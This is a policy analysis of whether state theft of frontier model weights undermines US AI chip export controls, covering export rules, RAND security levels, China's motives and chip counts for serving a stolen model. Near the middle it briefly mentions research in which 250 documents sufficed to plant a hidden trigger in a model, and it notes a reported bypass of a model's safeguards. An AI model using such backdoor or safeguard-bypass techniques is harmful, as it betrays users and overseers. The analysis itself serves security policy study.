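# Weight theft and the effectiveness of AI chip export controls

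## Model weights, AI chips and the rules on their export

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of AI chips, the processors used to build and run artificial intelligence models, and of the machines that make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, justified the restrictions on military grounds. It expected China to use advanced AI in weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. The restrictions also make it harder for Chinese companies to train frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A company that stole a finished model from an American laboratory could skip the training, because a model is a computer file that can be copied. How much the restrictions would matter after such a theft depends on how much the company would still need the chips to use the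 model.

### Weights, training and inference

The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude turn text into numbers, multiply and add those numbers through many layers, and turn the result back into text. The *weights* are the numbers that the model multiplies by. Training sets their values, and anyone with the file containing them can run the model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights plus a small number of other learned values). At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

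Before training, a model's weights are arbitrary and its output is gibberish. The training program feeds the model a passage of text and has it predict each next *token*, a unit of text that is a word or part of one. The program compares the predictions with the real text, works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers follow the main run with *post-training*, further training that makes the model better at following instructions and solving problems, and they use a good deal of computing power on trial runs along the way. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a regulation that set out the government's reasons for guarding weights, BIS estimated that training an advanced model takes thousands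 of advanced chips running for several months or more.

The same document explains why a thief would target the weights in particular. Developers often publish a model's design and supporting code, and competitors can reverse-engineer much of the rest with less effort than it takes to train new weights. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that developers build in against misuse.

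*Inference* is the use of a finished model. The weights no longer change, but the model has to repeat its calculation for every token it writes. A laboratory pays for training once per model, but pays for inference as long as anyone uses the model.

The computation needed to train a model can be roughly compared with the computation needed to run it. Each weight in use requires one multiplication and one addition, so a model that uses a trillion weights per token needs about two trillion operations to produce each token. If training took 10²⁶ operations, the threshold BIS set for the most advanced models in January 2025, the model would have to process 50 trillion tokens before running it had used as much computation as training it. A hundred million people, each using 10,000 tokens a day, would reach that total in fifty days. Someone who steals the model avoids the 10²⁶ training operations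 but still needs about two trillion operations for each token. The total is small for a few thousand users but large for the businesses and ministries of a large country.

### Accelerators and how to count them

An *accelerator*, or AI chip, is a processor built to do many multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 and is still commonly used for comparison, can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 11,700 H100s 100 days. Real runs fall well short of peak speed, so a developer needs more chips or more time.

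The processor repeatedly reads a model's weights from *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside it. In training, it does a lot of arithmetic for each number it reads, so calculation speed tends to be the limit. When a model writes text one token at a time, the processor has to read all the weights in use to produce one token for each user, so memory speed is often the limit. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, far too little for a model the size of Kimi K3. The operator has to spread such a model over many chips, which need fast links to one another.

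US export rules classify chips by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100's TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. BIS's strictest category starts at 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with high performance for their area. Analysts usually measure a mixed stock of chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, converts one BIS limit, 790 million TPP per country, into H100-equivalents. The limit equals 49,901 H100s, about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, or about 13,000 of the GB300.

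Both measures count only peak calculation speed. They leave out how fast a chip reads its memory, how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips, and how well the software uses it. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, but it reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast and produces noticeably more text on many inference jobs. The measures can also overstate how much work a stock of chips can do if the links between them are slow or the software is immature. BIS partly allowed for these gaps in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on some chips and set separate ceilings for TPP and memory speed. A total in H100-equivalents is therefore a fair first guide to how much training a country could do, but a poorer guide to how many users it could serve.

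### The chip rules since 2022

A company that wants to send a listed item to a listed destination must first apply to BIS for a licence, and BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless the applicant can show a strong reason to approve.

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require licences for advanced AI chips going to China, for computers that contain them, and for much of the equipment that makes them. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the technical thresholds and added more destinations. It also addressed an obvious way round the first rules by requiring a licence for deliveries anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM itself, which it called critical to AI training and inference at scale.

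The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries that the controls did not cover, and BIS responded by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Eighteen allies got a broad exemption, while China and the other countries under a US arms embargo remained barred. Most other countries were each limited to 790 million TPP through 2027, though approved data-centre operators could obtain more.

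That system never operated. In May 2025, the month in which companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another year and a half. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The office has no power to make BIS enforce anything, so the finding mostly added to the confusion.

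Meanwhile, BIS loosened one part of its policy towards China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, under conditions that include a cap on volume.

On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that the 2023 license requirement covering foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms had been in force without a break since 17 November 2023. Exporters had asked whether it still applied because BIS's Diffusion Rule had moved it into a section that BIS was no longer enforcing.

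The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres, in any country, that rent out significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The same regulation formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS's stated reasons also changed slightly. In 2025 it justified its chip limits mainly by what it takes to train an advanced model, but in November 2026 it listed both training and running advanced models as uses it wanted to prevent. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, likewise describes the series of rules since 2022 as a long and uneven effort to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for developing and deploying frontier models.

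### Export controls on weights

There has been much less law on weights. The main provision was ECCN 4E091, an entry that the Diffusion Rule added to the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods and technologies. It covered the weights of models that took 10²⁶ or more operations to train. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with a presumption of denial for most of the world. Companies from the United States and the eighteen allies could have moved weights among themselves, and to their own sites in most other countries, if they took prescribed security measures.

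BIS left out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also left out any closed model weaker than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to divert it. It did not restrict ordinary use of a model over the internet, through an app or a programming interface. The agency never enforced these rules, and in November 2026 it deleted 4E091 along with most of the Diffusion Rule.

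For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department imposed much stricter controls on two models. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, an order that places a licence requirement on a single firm. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood the government to be worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

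Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains what was new about the letter. The 2025 control had applied to weights, whereas the letter applied to the models themselves and treated remote use as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted selected partners for Mythos, and soon afterwards he withdrew the letter entirely. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post, which cited a new BIS evaluation of the risk of diversion.

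Neither measure would have stopped an intelligence service from breaking into a laboratory's network and stealing weights. A licence requirement affects only those who apply for a licence or fear the penalty for not applying, such as a cloud company with American customers. At most, 4E091 could have helped indirectly against theft. Its security conditions, as CSIS describes them, included limits on how fast anyone could draw data from the systems that hold weights, and a thief who has to remove terabytes slowly is easier to catch. Once weights are stolen, BIS wrote, they "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

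Export controls work better on chips than on weights. Chips are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and a buyer who needs fifty thousand must get them all across a border, whereas a thief needs only one copy of the weights. In January 2025 BIS relied on both controls together, reasoning that a hostile state without the weights of an advanced model would have to train its own, and could not do so without thousands of advanced chips. A state that steals the weights gets a model it may have been unable to train, but it still needs chips to run the model, improve it and build a successor. If China copied the weights of a frontier model, what would American limits on its chips still keep it from doing?

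## The argument that theft makes chip controls pointless

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece published in The Cipher Brief in spring 2025, warned that China could make up for its shortage of chips by stealing AI models. It described the most valuable targets as models that American laboratories were still testing or kept for their own research. The piece argued that Chinese developers who obtained one could use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to make smaller, cheaper models of similar ability and so "bypass U.S. semiconductor export controls".

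The author wanted better security at the laboratories and thought the chip controls were helping the United States keep its lead. Someone who doubts that any laboratory can keep a state out may draw a harsher conclusion from the same reasoning:

1. Chip controls work by denying a rival the compute (computing power) to train frontier models.
2. The weights of a frontier model contain the result of that compute.
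3. A determined state can steal the weights.
4. Whoever holds the weights has the capability.

Therefore chip controls achieve nothing while laboratories are insecure.

As stated, the argument has two gaps. First, premise 1 describes one way the controls work, but the conclusion follows only if it is the only way. If a shortage of chips also limits how much China can use a model, that limit remains after a theft. Second, premise 3 is only that a state *can* steal weights, but the conclusion follows only if a state has stolen them recently enough that the model is still among the best.

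Let *p* be the probability that China holds a stolen copy of a current frontier model, and let *r* be the share of the controls' value that survives such a theft. The controls are then worth 1 − *p* + *pr* of what they would be worth if theft were impossible. They achieve nothing only if *p* is 1 and *r* is 0. If *p* were 0.5 and *r* were 0.2, for example, 60% of their value would remain. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has a good estimate of either. Premise 3 is about *p*, and the other three premises are about *r*.

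### Four meanings of "pointless"

How much of the controls' effect survives a theft depends on what the United States wants them to prevent. "Pointless" could mean that they no longer keep China from getting access to a capability, using it widely, producing the next generation of models, or permanently closing the gap with American laboratories.

An intelligence service that wants a model to search some important programs for security flaws needs little beyond access to the model. It may have a few hundred users, and Chinese laboratories already own far more chips than such a group would probably need. According to the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. For this use, the argument that theft makes chip controls pointless is nearly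 right, because the thief would have the capability the controls were supposed to withhold, and tighter chip rules would not remove it.

Someone who steals a model avoids the computation needed to train it but still needs chips to run it. Serving a hundred million regular users can take as much computation within two months as another large training run. A shortage of chips would therefore still limit how many companies, ministries and military units could use the stolen model.

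A laboratory that wants to improve on a stolen model also needs compute for further training and many trial runs, and people who know what to try. An article in The Cipher Brief pointed out that some internal models may be good at this work, because American laboratories build them to produce training data or automate parts of AI research. Stealing such a model could therefore speed up the thief's own programme, but the thief would still need chips to run the experiments.

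Closing the gap permanently is even harder. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, said that Chinese models have tended to trail the leading American models by about half a year. Lohn leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If that estimate is right, a theft would let China catch up, but China would fall behind again when the victim finished its next model. To stay level, China would have to steal every generation or have enough compute to train competitive models itself. Theft could therefore defeat the controls where espionage is concerned and still do little to help China overtake the United States.

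### Whether a state can steal the weights

Most discussion of premise 3 starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff of the leading AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. They then defined five security levels according to the class of attacker each could probably stop, and listed the minimum defences needed to reach each level.

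| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | two |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies, which can run over 100 a year | four |
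| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | eight |

China would probably give high priority to stealing a frontier model's weights, so SL5 is the security level that matters most for premise 3. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 because some of the necessary measures did not exist. RAND thought that developing them might take about five years and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies.

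RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 defences would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore more useful as shared terms than as a measure of security, particularly against leading states.

Laboratories have not closed the gap since. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic designs its protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop those two groups. It has little reason to invent this weakness in its own security, though it knows less about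 its competitors. In *Security*, a talk on data-centre security, Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories had roughly finished SL2 and were working towards a solid SL3, and that a few had begun on parts of SL4. This is one specialist's estimate, because laboratories do not publish their levels.

Anthropic's written commitments have changed in the same way. Under its May 2025 policy, the ASL-3 security standard required strong protection of the weights against non-state attackers. According to Anthropic's published history of the policy (2026), the same revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the standard's scope. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In February 2026 the company completely rewrote the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause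 development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, but it now argues that some of its earlier promises make sense only if other companies match them. The new version includes an industry-wide recommendation that names SL4, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

The SL5 Task Force has been trying to make the highest security level achievable by building prototypes and working towards a standard that companies could adopt, according to multipliercg, in *Securing AI from exfiltration*. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what mattered most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first, ahead of special hardware to protect weights. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells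 security services to AI laboratories, but Irregular could not sell the top priority, government deterrence.

So a determined state probably can steal the weights, in the sense that no laboratory says it could reliably stop one, but some attempts might fail. The size of the files helps the defenders, as RAND noted, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems and requires two people to approve access to weights. The chance that at least one theft succeeds across several laboratories over several years could be high. The chance that China has the best current model is lower, and it would have to keep stealing new models to close the gap by theft.

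### China's motive

A state's ability to steal AI matters less if it has little reason to do so. Lohn told the commission on 30 April 2026 that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently. He said American companies are trying to build the most capable systems at almost any cost, while Chinese companies are trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for most purposes and cheap to develop. A country pursuing the second goal gains less from a copy of the best model.

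Lohn also described China as generally wary of American technology. China blocks American AI services, and at the time of his testimony it had bought none of the AI chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. He thought that the Communist Party wanted to build up domestic suppliers even if that meant shortages, and that it may fear losing access to foreign technology in a crisis. China also has reason to worry about what a foreign model may contain. Lohn cited research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. Anyone who stole an American model would also have to consider whether it contained such a trigger.

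He then gave three reasons why the motive for theft is growing. First, the best models have started to give a tactical advantage, above all in cybersecurity. In 2025, the company XBOW's AI system found more software flaws than any human competitor on a leading public ranking. Second, Anthropic had not released Mythos, the model that most impressed security specialists, so China could learn what the model could do only by stealing it. Third, AI companies held lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws. Those lists would be worth stealing in their own right, and using them would take hardly any chips.

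Part of this has changed since April. According to rud.is, Fable 5, which Anthropic released later, has the same weights as Mythos 5 but broader filters. China could therefore learn a good deal about the model from ordinary use. The blogger also considers GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable Chinese model, equally capable. If that is right, there may be less worth stealing than Lohn thought, but it is one person's opinion. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow, because tighter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make other ways of extracting a model's abilities more expensive.

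Lohn also mentioned commercial motives, because stolen weights, training methods and chips could all strengthen Chinese industry and weaken American companies' hold on world markets. But his most specific evidence concerns cyber operations, which require access for only a small number of skilled users. China's distrust of foreign models is mainly a reason not to build its economy or government on one. China therefore has the strongest reason to steal weights for cyber operations, the use that chip controls limit least.

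### The public record

No laboratory or government has publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. RAND's researchers counted one definite leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that was then among the strongest, citing reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Nobody has publicly tied either leak to a state.

Other known incidents involved designs and trade secrets. An article in The Cipher Brief cited a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed details of how the company designs its systems, and the 2024 US prosecution of a former Google employee for stealing AI trade secrets. DeepSeek's sudden success led to suspicions of outright theft. In April 2025 the University of Virginia's analysts concluded that they could not tell whether DeepSeek had used stolen weights, but they thought it unlikely because they saw none of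 the indirect signs they would expect.

At the end of March 2026, the source code of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, leaked. In April, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key that let them use its models without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the details. Access had been possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took weights or customer data.

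The contractors could send questions to Mythos Preview, but the model stayed on machines that Anthropic controlled, so Anthropic could cut off their access. A state that copied the weights would still have them after losing access to those machines. The outside tip is less reassuring, because it suggests that Anthropic's own monitoring missed the intrusion.

No theft by a state has been confirmed, but that is fairly weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public. The Virginia analysts added that probably only the victim would notice a theft of weights. A small group could use a stolen model secretly for years, but if the model had thousands of users, many more people could recognise it.

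Lohn described the reporting duties in California's and New York's AI laws as generic. Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". But a report to a regulator would not necessarily reach the public.

### What the other premises depend on

Supporters and critics of chip controls disagree about premise 1, the claim that the controls work by denying China the compute to train frontier models. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that defends the controls, says they are meant to slow and shrink China's progress at the frontier, not to stop it (FDD 2025). One stolen model would not defeat that purpose. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the Diffusion Rule as a more ambitious attempt to use chips as a chokepoint and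 preserve a decisive American lead. Theft does more damage to that plan. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that the danger does not grow in proportion to the compute used to train frontier language models, because an adversary can obtain capabilities useful for weapons by more specialised means. If they are right, controls aimed at frontier training miss part of the danger whether or not anyone steals a model.

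The amount of training the controls prevent also depends on how many chips China can still use. These are chips it bought before the rules tightened, smuggled chips, chips made by Huawei and others, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Premise 2, that the weights contain the result of the compute, is true of the stolen model itself. RAND chose to study weights because they combine the results of all the costly inputs, and cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Stealing a given model saves less money as time passes, though. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) uses an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $6 million two years later.

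The weights also contain only part of what a laboratory has learned. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, call the rest "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make training more efficient. From 2012 to 2023, such insights cut the compute needed for a given performance in language models by about two-thirds a year. A thief could work out some of them from the weights, but much of the knowledge is in code, documents and researchers' heads. Those are harder to protect than a file of weights, so a state that wanted the next generation of models would have reason to seek that knowledge too. In Lohn's example from chipmaking, stolen blueprints for the machine that prints the finest circuits leave out the decades of experience that engineers need to keep it running.

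Premise 4, that whoever holds the weights has the capability, rests on RAND's finding that a thief needs only two more things. One is the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, which the thief might infer from the weights. The other is the compute to run the model, whose cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. At that price, GPT-4's $78 million training cost would pay for about 16 trillion tokens, enough for a hundred million people to use 10,000 tokens a day each for sixteen days.

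Ord considers a future in which training stays at about GPT-4's scale while developers use 100 times as much compute to run each model. The thief would then avoid a modest training bill but face a much larger one for running the model. The scenario is deliberately simplified, and training has not stayed at that scale, but it shows a factor that premise 4 omits. How much of the capability a thief can use depends on how many tokens its users need and how many chips it takes to produce them.

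## How many chips it takes to run a stolen model

Premise 4 says that whoever holds the weights has the capability. One way to test it is to count the chips a thief would need to run the model. The number ranges from a few dozen to more than a million, depending on who will use the model. DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures about its own service in early 2025, which allow estimates of most of that range.

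### Fitting the model into memory

To run a model at a useful speed, an operator has to keep all its weights in the chips' fast memory (HBM). A model with two trillion parameters, which is between the sizes of DeepSeek's V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion), takes up 2 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so storing the weights takes 25 H100s. It would take 50 at 16 bits per parameter and 13 at 4 bits.

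The chips also need memory for each conversation. As a model reads a text, it calculates a set of numbers for every token and stores them in the KV cache, so that it does not have to process the whole text again for each new word. In models built like DeepSeek-V3, the cache takes about 70 kilobytes per token, according to *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a paper on planning such systems. A conversation of 5,000 tokens therefore needs 350 megabytes. An agent (a model that works through a long task by itself) that has read 100,000 tokens of files needs 7 gigabytes. Twenty-five full H100s have no room for either. Thirty would have 400 gigabytes to spare, enough for 57 such agents.

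Kimi K3's published weights, most of them already at 4 bits, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026). Eight chips with 192 gigabytes each have about that much memory, which leaves no room for conversations. Yotta Labs therefore puts the minimum at 2 terabytes of chip memory, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a proper service. V4 Pro fits on a single server. The cloud company Lambda ran it on eight Nvidia B200 chips, which handled 32 requests at once and wrote 28.5 tokens a second for each, several times faster than most people read.

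A thief needs between eight and about a hundred good chips to run a stolen frontier model at all. Export rules are unlikely to stop a large state from getting that many.

### Why tokens per chip vary so much

An H100 reads about 3.4 terabytes a second from its memory, according to Somala in *Ban the H20*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Suppose the two-trillion-parameter model uses all its weights for every token. Its 25 chips together read 85 terabytes a second, so they can go through the model's 2 terabytes of weights about 42 times a second, and a single user gets at most about 42 tokens a second. The arithmetic for those tokens would use about 0.3% of the chips' computing capacity, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for memory.

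Operators get round this by *batching*, in which the chips read the weights once and apply them to the next token of many conversations at the same time. If a hundred users shared each pass through the weights, the same 25 chips could in principle write 4,200 tokens a second. Batch size is limited because every conversation takes up memory and the chips must read its KV cache for each new token. Somala estimates that chips typically use about 10% of their calculation speed when writing text, compared with 30–50% in training.

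Many large models also use only part of their weights for each token. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called *experts*, and a small routing step picks a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most layers and picks eight, so it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. That cuts the arithmetic about eighteenfold. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), from the German company Aleph Alpha, explains that memory reads fall by less. Different conversations in a batch use different experts, so with a large batch the chips read nearly the whole model anyway. An operator needs many more users than with an ordinary model to get the same economy of scale.

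DeepSeek dealt with this by spreading the experts across many chips. It generates text on groups of 144 chips. Each chip holds only two of a layer's routed experts, plus one expert that every token uses, and applies them to tokens from many conversations. Separate groups of 32 chips process the incoming text. One group of each kind takes 176 chips, although the model's weights would fit on nine. LMSYS, an organisation that develops open-source software for running models, rebuilt the system on 96 H100s and reported in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) up to five times the output of a more conventional arrangement on the same chips.

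Serving a small group of users therefore costs far more per token than running a large service. This hardly matters to an intelligence agency, because its total cost is small anyway. A thief who wanted to serve millions of users would need the engineering as well as the chips, but Chinese engineers invented this method.

### DeepSeek's serving figures

The Chinese technology site 智东西 (2025) reproduced DeepSeek's figures for one day at the end of February 2025. The company's V3 and R1 models, which share a design, read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. On average they occupied 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but has slower links to other chips. The output per chip was

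168 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 1,814 chips ≈ 1,070 tokens a second.

Baptista's Reuters report on the same post gives a daily cost of $87,072 at $2 per chip-hour, which also works out to 1,814 chips. That confirms the chip count but not the token counts. DeepSeek is the only source for those, and it had some reason to look efficient. Still, LMSYS came within about 7% of DeepSeek's published speeds using its own software on rented H100s, so the figures are at least achievable.

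The average covers all the service's work, including reading input. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on running DeepSeek's models on Huawei hardware, lists rates of 9,213 tokens a second for a chip that reads input and 1,850 for one that writes output. At those rates, about 760 of the 1,814 chips were reading and 1,050 were writing. Reading took relatively little computation partly because 56% of the input repeated text DeepSeek had already processed and stored. Each chip handled about 4,950 input and output tokens a second combined, or 430 million a day.

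DeepSeek's users got only 20 to 22 tokens a second each. Serving each user faster requires smaller batches, which reduces output per chip, especially on older chips. In tests of R1 by the research firm SemiAnalysis, an H100 produced 554 tokens a second when each user received 54 a second, but only 149 when each received 100. The output of Nvidia's later GB200, which works in tightly linked groups of 72 chips, fell only from 6,310 to 4,728. Speed has become more important since DeepSeek published its figures. According to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), a financial news report on a study by a Chinese government research institute, Chinese models averaged 78 tokens a second in August 2026, up from 38 in 2025.

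The type of chip matters too, and peak calculation speed doesn't fully capture the difference. The H20, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, has 15% of the H800's calculation speed but reads its memory slightly faster. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that an eight-chip H20 server running R1 produced 5,700 output tokens a second. The H100 servers produced 17,400 to 22,300, depending on the test. The H20's output was therefore roughly a quarter to a third of the H100's, about twice what its calculation speed would suggest. Somala says that the H20 beats the H100 at small batch sizes, which may be true with a few users at a time, but it did not do so in these large-scale tests.

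### From one copy to a whole country

DeepSeek's rate of 1,070 tokens a second per chip gives a first estimate for larger groups of users. Ten thousand agents that each write 50 tokens a second without pause would need about 470 H800s, and a million would need about 47,000. Both estimates are too low for chips of that generation if each agent needs its 50 tokens in a single stream, because DeepSeek's users got less than half that speed. The estimates hold if each agent can split its work into two or three parallel streams.

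Long tasks also require more memory. If each of the million agents keeps 100,000 tokens of context in fast memory, the KV caches alone take up 7,000 terabytes, which is all the memory of 87,500 H100s. Operators can move a cache to cheaper storage while an agent waits for a program to finish. Newer model designs also shrink the cache. DeepSeek's V4 design cuts it by 90% compared with V3.2, according to 4o4 AI's summary of an Nvidia post.

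An ordinary chatbot for the whole country would take relatively few chips to run. About 602 million people in China had used generative AI by December 2025, according to the official figure in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. If each of them asked ten questions a day, at about 1,000 tokens per question, they would use 6 trillion tokens a day. At DeepSeek's rate of 430 million tokens per chip per day, that would take about 14,000 chips.

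Actual use has grown far beyond chat. 观察者网's *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026), a Chinese news site's survey of token statistics, puts China's total at 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and 140 trillion in March 2026. For June 2026 it gives an official core count of 175 trillion a day and a broader measure, covering more of the industry, of 500 trillion. Much of the growth comes from longer tasks. The site reports that a simple question uses about 1,000 tokens, while a coding agent that runs all day uses 7 million.

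Such totals normally include the tokens a model reads, so the relevant rate is DeepSeek's 430 million tokens per chip per day, which covers both input and output. At that rate, the official count would require about 410,000 chips and the broader one 1.2 million. The operator would also need spare chips for busy hours. DeepSeek's peak was 23% above its average, and a similar margin would raise the 1.2 million to about 1.4 million.

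This conversion is rough. For business customers, ChinaTalk assumes about 0.8 million tokens per hour from each H100-equivalent. At that rate, the June volumes would require between 9 million and 26 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimated China's entire stock at about 2.8 million, so Chinese operators must be getting far more out of their chips, or most of the tokens must take much less compute than ChinaTalk assumed. Agents probably explain part of the gap, since they resend the same growing context at each step. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* reports 82,770 tokens a second from one GB300, a top Nvidia chip, in a test that replays real coding sessions, where most of each request comes from stored results. If all of China's tokens took as little compute as those, 70,000 GB300s (about 270,000 H100-equivalents) could handle 500 trillion a day.

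DeepSeek-V3 is also small by current standards. A two-trillion-parameter model that used the same share of its weights would use about 110 billion per token, three times as many as V3, and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion. An unpublished American model may be larger or need more computation for other reasons. In Lambda's test, eight B200s generated 912 tokens a second in total with V4 Pro, or 114 per chip, about a tenth of what DeepSeek got from an older chip with a smaller model. A sparse model runs inefficiently on one server with 32 users, and a large service would do much better. But a model that needs ten times as much chip time per token as V3 is a reasonable pessimistic case for the thief.

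| Use | Tokens | H800s at DeepSeek's 2025 rate | H800s at ten times the cost per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One copy of a two-trillion-parameter model | memory sets the minimum | 25–30 | 25–300 |
| 10,000 agents | 500,000 written a second | 470 | 4,700 |
| Chat for 600 million people | 6 trillion a day | 14,000 | 140,000 |
| A million agents | 50 million written a second | 47,000 | 470,000 |
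| All Chinese use in June 2026, official count | 175 trillion a day | 410,000 | 4.1 million |
| All Chinese use in June 2026, broader count | 500 trillion a day | 1.2 million | 12 million |

The number of chips needed to run one copy of a model that is expensive to run depends on why it is expensive. A model that uses more of its weights per token but is the same size still fits on the same chips, while a model ten times as large needs ten times the memory.

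### Ord's argument about inference costs

The table bears directly on Toby Ord's argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that stolen weights lose value as inference grows, because a thief faces large running costs. When Ord wrote the essay in 2025, developers had begun to improve their models by letting them compute for longer on each problem, as well as by training them more. This reduces the number of copies that a given set of chips can run at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had estimated that the chips used to train a model could then run millions of copies of it. If each copy uses 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only one-hundredth as many. The same limit applies to a thief, which probably has fewer chips.

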